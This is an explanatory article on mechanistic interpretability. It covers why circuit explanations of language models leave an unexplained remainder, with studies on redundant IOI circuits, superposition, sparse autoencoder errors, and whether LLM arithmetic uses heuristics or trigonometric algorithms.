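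For IOI, they found two circuits, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289. With every other edge set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one on 100% of prompts. The circuits shared 96 edges, for a Jaccard index of 4.1%. On eight other benchmark tasks, such as choosing between "herself" and "himself", pairs of circuits overlapped by 5–11%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

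A and B share about twice as many edges as expected by chance, despite the penalty, although Chen and colleagues describe their 4.1% overlap as close to chance. Two random selections of the same sizes from the model's 32,491 edges would share about 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9%. Without the penalty, two searches from different random seeds found circuits that overlapped by 18.5%. A includes 68% of the model's components and B includes 73%. These components overlap by 64%, compared with about 54% for random selections, so the circuits differ mostly in how they connect the components.

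Accuracy shows only which name has the higher logit, so a circuit could pick the right name every time with half of the model's logit difference and still leave a large remainder. Chen and colleagues also ran a different search method with two training targets. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6% when they only had to choose the right name and 34% when they had to match the full model's output probabilities. The circuits in the second case were larger, but the result suggests that stricter targets leave fewer alternative circuits.

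### Does circuit B work in the intact model?

The model's accuracy with one circuit removed casts doubt on Chen and colleagues' argument that their circuits differ from backups because they are all active during normal operation. If B were an independent pathway, it should keep working when researchers remove A. The model without A still has 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges, along with about 30,000 others, yet it chose the right name on only 46.2% of prompts, slightly worse than guessing. The model without B chose the right name on 45.8%.

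B may depend on the 96 edges it shares with A. The search makes this more likely, because it rewarded A for including edges that the rest of the model needs. Or the other 30,000 edges may interfere with B unless they are switched off. Researchers could test this by removing all of A except the 96 shared edges. The remaining model would contain all of B, so if it still failed, B would work only with the other edges switched off.

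A circuit that does the task in isolation under zero ablation may therefore not do it in the intact model. A much smaller circuit from the same study seems to be an example. Chen and colleagues ran the search 20 times and found only 11 edges common to all 20 circuits. From these edges they extracted a three-edge circuit that was 86.7% accurate in isolation. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to the values of head 7 in layer 10, and from there to the output.

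This is the copy-suppression head, which normally works against the right answer. It probably succeeds in isolation because the circuit keeps no edges into its queries or keys. Without that input, the head should attend equally to all earlier tokens. "John" occurs twice in the prompt and "Mary" once, so the head suppresses "John" more, and "Mary" gets the higher score. In the intact model, the head attends mostly to "Mary".

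Chen and colleagues also removed these three edges from the full model. Removing any one of them left the accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so they conclude that no single edge is indispensable. But removing any two reduced it to about 31%, as low as removing all three did. If the edges mattered only as links in a chain, removing one would do as much damage as removing two. They must also affect the model in other ways, and removing one edge at a time doesn't show this.

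### The subset-sum argument

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that a task should have several circuits. They assign each edge a list of numbers measuring how much it changes the model's relevant outputs on each test prompt. If these effects are additive, a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' lists, and two circuits with nearly equal sums behave alike. A large network has so many possible circuits that some must have nearly equal sums.

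Suppose a network has 30 edges and a circuit is any 10 of them, which gives about 30 million possible circuits. Suppose also that the output consists of two numbers, and we divide the range of each into 1,000 intervals, narrow enough that differences within an interval don't matter. This gives a million possible pairs of intervals, so the average pair contains 30 circuits. Only a limited number of circuits can overlap heavily with any given circuit. If a pair of intervals contains more circuits than that, at least two of them must be largely different. Those two circuits have such similar outputs that they will choose the same answer, provided the right answer leads by a large enough margin.

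The guarantee weakens quickly as more numbers have to match. With three numbers instead of two, the example has a billion combinations of intervals and only 30 million circuits, so no two circuits need to match. The proof uses a simplified graph with one edge for each head and MLP, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and at most about 6 × 10⁴⁵ circuits of any one size. With 100 intervals per number, the proof guarantees a match on at most 22 numbers, such as the logit differences on 22 prompts. If the same argument held for the 32,491 edges used in the experiments, it would guarantee a match on about 1,080 numbers for circuits of A's size.

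The argument also requires the edges' contributions to be additive. Wu and Barez (2026) point out in *Query Circuits* that the effect of corrupting two edges together is generally not the sum of their separate effects. Additivity is a better approximation when changes to a model are small than when a circuit silences 96% of the model's edges.

Even if the contributions do add up, the counting only shows that two circuits agree with each other, and both could fail in the same way. The proof separately assumes that the circuits' logits stay close to the full model's, which is most of what it would need to show. The proof makes it plausible that different circuits can have the same output, but it doesn't show that the intact model uses more than one of them. Chen and colleagues attribute the coincidences to superposition ("Is the remainder caused by features in superposition?"). The existence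 of several good circuits also affects what a small remainder can prove ("Can a wrong hypothesis leave almost no remainder?").

### Removing a circuit and searching again

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, searched directly for a backup circuit and found none. The task was to predict whether a sentence continues with a person or a thing. "The victim was examined by the" should continue with a person, and "The victim was blinded by the" with a thing. They compared the average logit of several hundred nouns for people with the average logit of several hundred nouns for things.

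Researchers found a circuit with at least 85% faithfulness in GPT-2 small and in each of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They then removed all of each circuit's edges and searched the rest of the model for another circuit. The best one they found had a faithfulness of 0.0004 in GPT-2 small and lower in the other models. Removing only the 20 highest-ranked edges was nearly as damaging. The best circuit they found then had a faithfulness between 0.016 and 0.056.

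These 20 edges were unusually important. Punzo and colleagues also removed more than 100 other sets of 20 highly ranked edges from each model, and faithfulness never fell below 0.58. They acknowledge that a backup could be spread over many more edges, or that a different search objective might find one.

This test would also miss parallel pathways that start from the same connection. One of the highest-ranked connections runs from the input to the first MLP, which seems to prepare information about the verb for later layers. Suppose two pathways each add 1.5 to the score and both need this connection. Removing it disables both, so a new search finds nothing. But a circuit that contains the connection and only one of the pathways leaves half of the behaviour unexplained. The result is therefore evidence against a compact backup independent of the circuit, but not against parallel pathways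 that share their early steps.

This is compatible with what Chen and colleagues found. When either team removed a whole circuit, the rest of the model could not do the task. Chen and colleagues let circuit B reuse edges from A with a penalty, whereas Punzo and colleagues ruled out every edge of the original circuit. When Chen and colleagues banned only the three edges of their smallest circuit, they too failed to find an IOI circuit with more than 80% accuracy. They succeeded only after splitting the prompts into two groups by which name comes first.

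The ablations differed as well. Chen and colleagues set the removed edges to zero, which can activate a pathway that responds to a missing signal. Punzo and colleagues replaced activations with those from the paired prompt, where the correct noun is of the opposite kind. This made the signal wrong rather than missing, so a backup like M3 in Redwood Research's example would have stayed inactive.

### Measuring what a second pathway adds

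To find out whether a parallel pathway causes a remainder, researchers should keep the original circuit running while they search for additions to it. For example, circuit A might have a faithfulness of 87%, and candidate pathway B might score 60% alone. If A and B together score 97%, B accounts for 10 percentage points of the remainder. If together they score 87%, B adds nothing while A is working, despite scoring 60% alone. Researchers should then repeat the test with another kind of ablation and with random additions of the same size as B.

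Zhang and colleagues similarly added heads to the IOI circuit to reproduce GPT-2 small's errors. Some of those heads read the object in the sentence, so at least on those prompts, the added heads were not simply a second copy of the circuit.

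## Is the remainder caused by features in superposition?

Superposition can cause a remainder when a hypothesis describes whole heads or neurons, because each may carry parts of several features. But overlapping features don't by themselves raise a scrubbed model's average loss, as long as the rest of the network treats the overlap as noise. Circuits built from features instead of components are smaller and easier to read, but they rely on an error term that nobody can interpret, and much of the remainder ends up there.

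### When a neuron carries several features

Suppose a model represents "the subject is plural" with three neurons, which carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the signal. Each neuron also responds to something else, such as French text or computer code. A circuit with only the first neuron leaves 40% of the signal unexplained. A circuit with all three explains the whole signal on simple English sentences, but it also includes the neurons' responses to French and code.

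If researchers ablate the three neurons on mixed text, the model also gets worse at French, so the neurons look more important for plurals than they are. Causal scrubbing has the opposite problem, because it can leave a remainder even when a hypothesis is right about plurals. Labeling these "plural neurons" implies that their activations on any two plural sentences are interchangeable, but swapping them may carry the signal for French into an English sentence and raise the loss. The induction head that also predicts repeats of earlier tokens is a real example of a component with a second function.

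### Interference in a toy model

Redwood Research worked through the smallest case of superposition, using a model from *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* by Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022). The task is to compute y = ax₁² + bx₂² from two inputs, and the model has only one neuron for both:

ỹ = (cx₁ + dx₂)² + e = c²x₁² + d²x₂² + 2cd·x₁x₂ + e

The first two terms, the squares, are useful. The cross term, 2cd·x₁x₂, is unwanted interference that arises because two features share a neuron. The hypothesis is that the model computes the two squares and that the cross term is noise. To test this, researchers keep the squares and replace the cross term with its value on another input.

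Call the cross term I and the rest of the model's error R, so that R = (c² − a)x₁² + (d² − b)x₂² + e. The average squared loss is then

E[(R + I)²] = E[R²] + 2E[RI] + E[I²]

We assume that the inputs are independent, with mean zero and variance one. Multiplying out RI gives terms in x₁³x₂, x₁x₂³ and x₁x₂, which each average to zero, so the middle term vanishes. The last term is 4c²d², so interference adds that much to the loss. The general loss formula in Scherlis and colleagues gives the same value.

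A cross term I′ from another input has the same average square and is also unrelated to R, so the expected loss does not change at all. The individual outputs do change. Their mean squared difference from the original outputs is E[(I − I′)²] = 4c²d² + 4c²d² = 8c²d². Unstructured interference therefore leaves no remainder in average loss, but it does leave one if researchers compare outputs. A comment on *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* objects to KL divergence as a score for this reason. (The section "Can a wrong hypothesis leave almost no remainder?" covers the choice between the two measures.)

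For example, suppose a = b = 1, and each input is zero 90% of the time and otherwise √10 or −√10 with equal probability. The lowest loss is 3.27, reached when c² and d² are both about 0.82, compared with 9 if the neuron handles only one input. Interference accounts for 2.68 of the 3.27, all of it from the 1% of cases in which both inputs are active. Resampling moves these large errors to a different 1% of cases. The loss stays at 3.27, but the mean squared difference between the outputs before and after resampling is 5.36.

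Sharing neurons between features helps here because the inputs are rarely active. Scherlis and colleagues measure this by kurtosis, which for these inputs is the average fourth power. It is 10 in the example and 3 for a normal distribution. In their model, features never share a neuron when the kurtosis is 3 or below. Above 3, the model tends to give each of the most important features its own dimension, leave out the least important ones and let the rest overlap.

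A remainder does appear if the network compensates for the interference. Suppose a later component subtracts half of the cross term, and researchers resample the cross term but not that component. The component then corrects an error that is no longer there. The loss can also come out too low if researchers split the cross term into two equal halves and resample each separately, because the halves partly cancel. The table shows how much interference adds to the loss in each case, with c and d unchanged.

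| Case | Added loss | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4c²d² | 2.68 |
| Cross term resampled | 4c²d² | 2.68 |
| Two halves resampled separately | 2c²d² | 1.34 |
| Original model with compensation | c²d² | 0.67 |
| Cross term resampled, compensation left alone | 5c²d² | 3.35 |

The saving in the third row could hide a mistake elsewhere in a hypothesis. The fourth and fifth rows show the case Redwood Research cares about, where the model uses the interference and the hypothesis doesn't account for this.

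Unlike x₁ and x₂, many real features are correlated, so the cross terms may carry some useful information, and resampling them would then raise the loss. Redwood Research also concedes that such an explanation must be as large as the model would be if every feature had its own component, and that the method only tests a proposed list of features and doesn't find them.

Separating interference from useful computation is harder in a trained network. The article on interference weights in the Transformer Circuits Thread considers expanding a model so that features no longer have to share dimensions, then training it further to see which weights are still needed. But features are often slightly mixed, so the loss may slightly favour keeping the interference. The further training may also change the features or add useful weights that the original model lacked.

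### Circuits made of features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, replaced heads and neurons with features from sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. Each one splits an activation x into

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here v₁ is the direction of the first feature, f₁ is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. The error ε is whatever the features don't account for, so the two sides are exactly equal. In these autoencoders, the errors made up 1–15% of the variance in the activations.

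The researchers treated every feature and every error as a node in the graph. They then looked for circuits for subject-verb agreement, using pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it.

This comparison favours the feature circuits, because an error node is a whole vector with hundreds of dimensions and a neuron is a single number. Marks and colleagues therefore also tested their circuits without error nodes. Removing the attention and MLP autoencoders' errors did limited damage, but removing the residual stream autoencoders' errors severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score any circuit could reach. *RelP* (2025), which introduces another way to estimate each node's effect, reports the same pattern.

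Errors in the residual stream may matter more because they can contain a bit of every feature the autoencoder missed, from any earlier layer. Averaging out the errors at every layer may also push the model further from normal with each layer, so part of their larger effect may be an artefact of the test. The errors don't seem to contain a second complete mechanism for the task, because the model could no longer do it when the researchers ablated just a few nodes of the feature circuit and left every error in place.

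The most readable circuits leave large remainders. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete" rather than "managers", the researchers interpreted a circuit of 86 nodes, which they had kept small so that people could label every node. In their account, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others recognise where the clause about the managers ends and carry the information about the subject past it. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.21, so it leaves 79% of the behaviour unexplained.

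Researchers could avoid error nodes by returning to neurons, which need no reconstruction. If *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* is right, this may not require enormous circuits. But each neuron may represent several features, and crowdworkers in the study by Marks and colleagues rated neurons as much harder to interpret than autoencoder features.

### How much of the effect passes through errors?

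Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) uses a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder. It takes an MLP's input and uses sparse features to predict what that MLP and all later ones will add to the residual stream. In a full replacement model, these predictions replace every MLP's output. A local replacement model also adds back the prediction errors for one prompt, which restores the original outputs.

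The local version has no remainder in the usual sense, because its output matches the model's exactly, however bad the transcoder is. The unexplained part appears in the graph as error nodes, which still affect the output. Anthropic therefore grades its graphs with two scores. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, weighted by how much each node affects the output. The replacement score is the share of the effect on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt's tokens rather than to errors.

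The share of an effect that passes through errors can be much larger over a whole computation than in a single step. Suppose every node gets 80% of its input from features and 20% from errors, so the completeness score is 80%. Tracing back one step loses 20% of the effect to errors. After five steps, only 0.8⁵, or 33%, can be traced through features, and errors account for the other 67%. A graph with a good completeness score can therefore leave most of the path from prompt to answer unexplained.

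Tests with the full replacement model are stricter. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small. Using the features alone, the replacement model made the same top prediction as the original on 59% of tokens, which is consistent with Anthropic's results.

Goodfire then traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier research had found neurons in GPT-2 small that promote end years later than the start year, whatever the start year is. In Goodfire's trace, the most influential feature for the answer "18" instead mostly promoted numbers above 60, with no clear dependence on the start year, so it would support "62" even when the start year was 1790. Another feature was active only for start years between 06 and 14 and promoted end years between about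 10 and 30.

These features may work together to produce the right comparison, since the researchers measured each one's effect in isolation and chose them using only one prompt. But a collection of features, each for a narrow range of years, is a different account of the task from a few neurons that compare any two years. Adding the errors back would make either account match the model's output, so the output can't show which is closer to what the model does.

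### What is in an autoencoder's error?

If the errors consist of features that the autoencoder has not learned, a large enough autoencoder should capture them. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested this on hundreds of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

Engels and colleagues first tried to predict the error from the original activation with a linear map, a matrix that takes x and outputs a guess at ε. If the autoencoder leaves out certain directions, such a map can find them. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. They call the part the map predicts linear error and the rest nonlinear error. The size of the error was easier to predict, with a linear formula explaining 70–95% of its variance. Large and small autoencoders also did badly on mostly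 the same tokens.

In the middle layers, the linear error shrank as autoencoders got larger, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant for a given number of active features. In a made-up example, a small autoencoder might leave 25% of the variance unexplained, with 15 points of linear error and 10 of nonlinear error. A much larger one might leave 17% unexplained, with 7 points of linear error and the same 10 of nonlinear error. If the trend continued, no autoencoder with the same number of active features could leave less than 10% unexplained. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as autoencoders got larger, so this limit may not exist in every layer.

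Engels and colleagues suggest that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features than the linear error does. To check, they trained a new autoencoder on each error, which left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear error and 59% for the nonlinear error. Features from the linear error also scored about 5 percentage points higher on interpretability, as measured with a language model. These differences fit the prediction, but they are small, and neither error was easy to break into sparse features.

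The nonlinear error affects the model's performance. When the researchers added one part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's loss recovered roughly in proportion to that part's size, whichever part it was. In GPT-4, replacing the activations at just one layer with their reconstructions raised the loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

An earlier study found that autoencoder errors raised the loss more than random changes of the same size, which suggested that the errors are unusually harmful. Engels and colleagues report that in follow-up work this difference disappeared when the random change pointed from one real activation towards another. So the errors seem to do about as much harm as any change of that size in a direction the model normally uses.

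A poor choice of which features to activate also doesn't explain most of the nonlinear error. A better method for choosing them reduced the total error by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. Features from the previous layer's components predicted up to about 10% of the total error. Researchers could use these predictions to connect some error nodes to the rest of a circuit, but most of each error would remain unexplained.

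The evidence suggests that superposition causes part of the remainder, because some of the error behaves like features that a larger dictionary would separate. But it doesn't show that larger dictionaries will remove the whole remainder.

### Are the features the model's own variables?

Even a dictionary with no error could describe the wrong variables. In the comments on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq imagined a network that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers for traits such as furriness, size and tail length, and the next thirty use these numbers to draw the animal. A sparse autoencoder trained on the later layers would probably find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might add "fat giraffe".

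The later layers don't use a variable for giraffes. If researchers set the fifty numbers to fit a unicorn, the network would draw one, even if its training data contained no unicorns. An explanation in terms of animals would not predict this. Bushnaq argues that sparse features may reflect clusters in the data, while a network that generalises well would use a few variables that are active together in many combinations. Training an autoencoder to keep most features inactive steers it away from those variables.

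The objection also provides another possible reason that errors shrink slowly as dictionaries grow. Even if each of the fifty variables had only two possible values, there would be about 10¹⁵ combinations. Features for common animals would cover the common combinations, and each larger dictionary would cover a few more of the rare ones.

The blogger nostalgebraist replied that language models differ from the animal network because they do a huge number of tasks but only about one at a time. The height of an animal, the mood of a Latin verb and the state of a piece of Rust code rarely matter together, so a model can reuse the same dimensions for different tasks. The variables for each task are then sparse overall, even if they are all active together during that task. An autoencoder with limited space may learn fifty features for an animal's attributes rather than a thousand for separate animals,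 because it needs the room for other tasks.

This reply depends on the dictionary being small compared with the number of tasks. A much larger dictionary would reduce the pressure to economise on features, so they should shift from attributes towards animals. The observations so far fit both positions, because larger autoencoders learn some features that smaller ones lack and also split existing features into finer versions. Goodfire's feature for start years between 06 and 14 looks more like "fat giraffe" than like a general variable for the year.

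Sam Marks described an experiment that tested a weaker version of the objection, that the features come only from the data. With Aaron Mueller and David Bau, he trained autoencoders on the MLPs of Pythia-70M after setting the model's weights to random values. The best features each responded to a single word, such as "man", but most features responded to more than 10% of tokens with no obvious pattern. Features from the trained model looked much better. The features therefore depend on what the model has learned. But Bushnaq's animal network is also trained, so this result doesn't rule out his main objection.

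Interventions are stronger evidence. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. They judged 55 of the 67 features in its circuit irrelevant to profession and removed them. On a balanced test set, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the share of its answers that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. The labels people gave the features thus predicted how the classifier would behave on new combinations of gender and profession, which is what an explanation has to do in the unicorn example. This case is much simpler, though, because there are only two properties to separate.

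Lawrence Chan, one of the researchers behind causal scrubbing, argued in February 2026 that features can be useful without being the model's own variables. His post, *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability*, describes a network that recognises blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes. Researchers could describe it with two variables, colour and shape, with one feature for each of the four kinds of object, or with one feature for each of the twenty images they tested. As an autoencoder gets larger, it might move from the first description to the second and then the third.

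In that progression, the reconstruction error falls to zero while the explanation becomes a list of memorised examples. A smaller remainder can therefore come with a worse account of the algorithm. Chan still thinks the four-feature description can be useful. If the network treats all red cubes alike, researchers can test it on a few red cubes instead of every image. But the description might fail on a new kind of object, for which the two-variable description might still work. He adds that, as far as he knows, researchers have identified a network's true basic variables with certainty only in toy models.

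A single dictionary may not be able to list all of a layer's variables. Suppose some circuits in a layer look up facts about particular animals, while others use attributes such as size, and both read the same fifty dimensions. With a dictionary of 1,000 animals, the circuits that look up facts are simple, but a circuit that reads size connects to as many as 1,000 features. With a dictionary of fifty attributes, the size circuit is simple, but a circuit that looks up a fact about cats needs up to fifty connections. Combining the two dictionaries doesn't help, because each already accounts for the whole activation, so their sum would count everything twice.

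Parameter decomposition, an approach Bushnaq has worked on, tries to avoid this by splitting the model's weights, rather than its activations, into simple components. These should add up to the original weights, with only a few needed on any one input. Researchers then infer the features from the directions each component reads and writes, so two circuits in the same layer can use different sets of features. Since the components add up to the full model, there is no error node for each activation. The remainder is the change in the model's output when researchers remove the components that are supposedly not needed on that input.

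## Does the remainder mean the model uses heuristics, not one algorithm?

A remainder is evidence of heuristics only if it persists after researchers divide the task into narrower ones. Any single-algorithm hypothesis will leave a remainder if the model combines hundreds of partial rules, but also if it runs one algorithm on half of the prompts and another on the rest. Most of the evidence comes from addition, where it is clear what a correct algorithm would have to do.

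### A clean algorithm for addition

Small networks trained on modular addition often learn a clean algorithm. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. The network represents each number as an angle, with 30° per step if there are 12 numbers. The 8 becomes 240° and the 6 becomes 180°. Together they make 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the angle for 2. Networks can add angles using sines and cosines:

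cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

Neel Nanda and others worked out this method in 2023, and researchers now call it the Clock algorithm. To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.87. Because this gap is small, these networks use several circles at once. On a second circle with 150° per step, the neighbours would score −0.87, and adding the scores from both circles would give the right answer 2 and every other candidate at most 1. In *Assign and Add* (2026), the inputs to a small transformer's neurons match the formula for this algorithm almost perfectly.

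If researchers propose the Clock for such a network, the remainder should be small for every pair of numbers. If they overlook one circle, the remainder grows in a regular way. The right answer loses part of its lead over the same neighbours on every problem, and adding the circle to the hypothesis makes the remainder small again.

If the model uses a collection of heuristics, the remainder depends on which rules apply to a problem, so it varies irregularly from one sum to the next. Adding a rule to the hypothesis shrinks the remainder only on the inputs that rule covers.

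A large remainder could also mean that the network runs a clean algorithm other than the one proposed. Some one-layer networks learn a different algorithm for modular addition, known as the Pizza algorithm. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, found that a one-layer transformer for adding long numbers uses distinct algorithms for different digit positions. The model's loss was high on one rare kind of problem, which they identified and explained.

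### A bag of heuristics

Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and they may learn it differently. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues mainly studied Meta's Llama3-8B on prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300. Each of these numbers is a single token, so the model has to produce the whole answer at once.

To find the circuit, they replaced one component's activation with its activation on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. Only a few attention heads mattered, and these copied the two numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt. There, the MLPs in the second half of the network computed the answer. With everything outside the circuit set to its average, faithfulness was 0.96 across the four operators. Faithfulness is based on the right answer's logit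 divided by the highest logit, so a circuit that gives a wrong answer a slightly higher logit can still score well.

Nikankin and colleagues then measured the effect of each neuron in those later MLPs. Keeping the 200 most important neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, was enough for high faithfulness. The MLPs in the first half of the network kept all their neurons in this test. The important neurons varied by operator, and roughly 45% of each operator's set was unique to it.

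That left 3,200 neurons per operator, from 16 layers. The researchers plotted how active each one was for every pair of numbers, and saw five types of rule:

- **Range:** one of the numbers or the answer lies in a certain range, such as 240 to 270.
- **Modulo:** one of the numbers or the answer leaves a certain amount when divided, such as 2 when divided by 5.
- **Pattern:** certain digits match, for example a 5 in the tens place.
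- **Identical operands:** the two numbers are the same.
- **Multi-result:** the neuron promotes a few unrelated answers, such as 1, 2, 7 and 8. This type occurs only in division.

To sort the neurons automatically, they compared the list of prompts each rule covers with an equally long list of the prompts on which each neuron is most active. For rules that promote answers directly, they instead listed the prompts on which the neuron contributes most to the right answer. If the two lists shared at least 60% of their prompts, they counted the neuron as implementing the rule. By this standard, 91% of the neurons implement at least one rule.

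This standard is strict for narrow rules but lenient for broad ones. "The first number is even" covers half of all prompts, so a neuron with a random pattern would match it at 50%. There are also many rules to match, including about 250 of the modulo type alone, counting both numbers and the answer.

The other 9%, or about 290 neurons per operator, fitted no type, and their activations showed no clear pattern. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that these neurons may follow rules people don't recognise. They can't simply be noise, because the researchers selected them for their effect on the answer. The 91% is a share of neurons, not of performance, so the unclassified neurons could account for much more or much less than 9% of the behaviour.

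### The knockout tests

To test the rules, Nikankin and colleagues zeroed all the neurons that implement a given rule. Accuracy on prompts the rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and usually fell less on other prompts. In a second test, they took one prompt at a time and zeroed neurons whose rules cover it. This lowered accuracy far more than zeroing the same number of neurons whose rules do not. The second test gave similar results in three other models, including Llama3-70B. In Pythia-6.9B, zeroing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

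These tests show that the neurons matter on the prompts their rules cover, but they are weaker evidence against a single algorithm. The sorting method picks neurons that are active on those prompts, and zeroing an active neuron generally does more damage than zeroing an inactive one, so the parts of a Clock would show the same difference.

In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so its errors did not come from a shortage of rules. Those neurons added slightly less to the right answer's logit.

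### One addition, step by step

In 187 + 67 = 254, both numbers being added end in 7, and one neuron in layer 17 responds to numbers that end in 2 or 7. It doesn't promote any obvious answers, so it probably passes information to later layers. In the last layer, another neuron responds to sums between about 240 and 270. The ten numbers it promotes most are 250 to 259, with 254 at the top. A third neuron responds to sums with a 6 in the tens place, so it should stay inactive here.

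Other neurons have to single out 254. The table shows how four rules could do this together, with made-up strengths:

| Rule | 254 | 256 | 244 | 154 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sum is between 240 and 270 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The tens digit is 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| The last digit is 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The sum is even | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |

None of these rules is enough by itself, but 254 is the only answer that fits them all. Removing the rule for even sums still leaves 254 as the top answer, while removing the rule for the last digit leaves it tied with 256. This is one reason removing a whole rule lowers accuracy by only 29 points on average.

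Suppose researchers propose that the model works out each digit separately, so their hypothesis includes every rule except the range rule. It explains 4 of the 6 points, leaving a remainder of one third. If no range rule applies to 87 + 67 = 154, the same hypothesis leaves no remainder on that problem.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that large models use a version of the Clock. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers below 100. In their account, a model stores each number on a helix, which combines a straight line with four circles. Positions on the circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, respectively, so 36 and 46 share a position on the period-10 circle but not on the period-100 circle.

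To test whether GPT-J represents numbers as a helix, researchers gave it a problem with the wrong first number, then inserted the right number's activation at one layer. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 8.34. Inserting a reconstruction from the helix, which has nine components, raised it by 7.21. A reconstruction from nine general-purpose directions, chosen to capture as much of the variation in the activations as possible, raised it by 6.13. The helix did worse than those directions on three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so it probably isn't everything the model stores about a number.

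In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two helices to the end of the prompt. MLPs 14–18 then build a helix for the sum, and MLPs 19–27 turn it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough to complete 80% of the prompts. Replacing each of these neurons' inputs with a formula made of waves with the four periods preserved about 75% of the performance, Kantamneni and Tegmark found.

They could not determine how the MLPs combine two helices into one, which is the central step of the algorithm. They also acknowledge that the Clock could be one method in an ensemble. The helix for the sum had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, which they attribute to its different type of MLP.

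In the same year, Anthropic described parallel paths for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. On 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another looks up that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the one, so a hypothesis based on that explanation would have left a large remainder. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that track the sum's last digit and its tens digit, and one that tracks whether the sum is odd or even.

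### Do the accounts conflict?

To a large extent, these accounts describe the same neurons at different levels. A neuron that responds to numbers ending in 2 or 7 follows a modulo rule, but its activity also repeats every five numbers, so the wave formula fits it too. The accounts roughly correspond as follows:

| Heuristic | Part of the helix | Path in Claude |
|---|---|---|
| The sum is in a certain range | Straight line and period 100 | Rough estimate |
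| The sum has a certain last digit | Period 10 | Last-digit lookup |

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found both levels in 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron alone looks like a heuristic, but the outputs of a group add up to an arrow that points to the right place on that group's circle. Zeroing the 28 neurons lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in that layer's MLP lowered it only to 86%.

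The model uses the same neurons for questions such as "what month is six months after August?". It first adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activations from "6 + 8 =" into another question about months, the model tended to answer "February". They also copied activations from questions about months into additions. In 63% of the cases they tested where the model had named the wrong month, it had computed the right sum. The model therefore seems to reuse the sum as a variable across tasks, which we would not expect if it had an unrelated set of rules for each one.

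The remainder in this study is also the regular kind. Most of the drop from 95% to 86% came from problems with two large numbers, so the researchers suspect they missed some neurons with long periods. Automatic searches could easily miss parts of such a mechanism. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) used a gradient-based method to look for the 28 neurons, and only 17 of them were among the method's top 40 for addition.

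The case for a single algorithm is weaker for longer numbers, which require carrying. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied Olmo-3-7B-Instruct as it wrote out its working. Simple classifiers could read from its activations whether a column received a carry. Dalton then used two methods to try to switch that carry on or off, which should have changed one digit of the answer. One method produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of 64 cases, and the other never did. Dalton notes that the results can't settle whether the model has no single variable for the carry or the interventions missed it.

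*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small model trained on multiplication learned an explicit carry, and suggests that large models lack one because their training data never required them to carry systematically.

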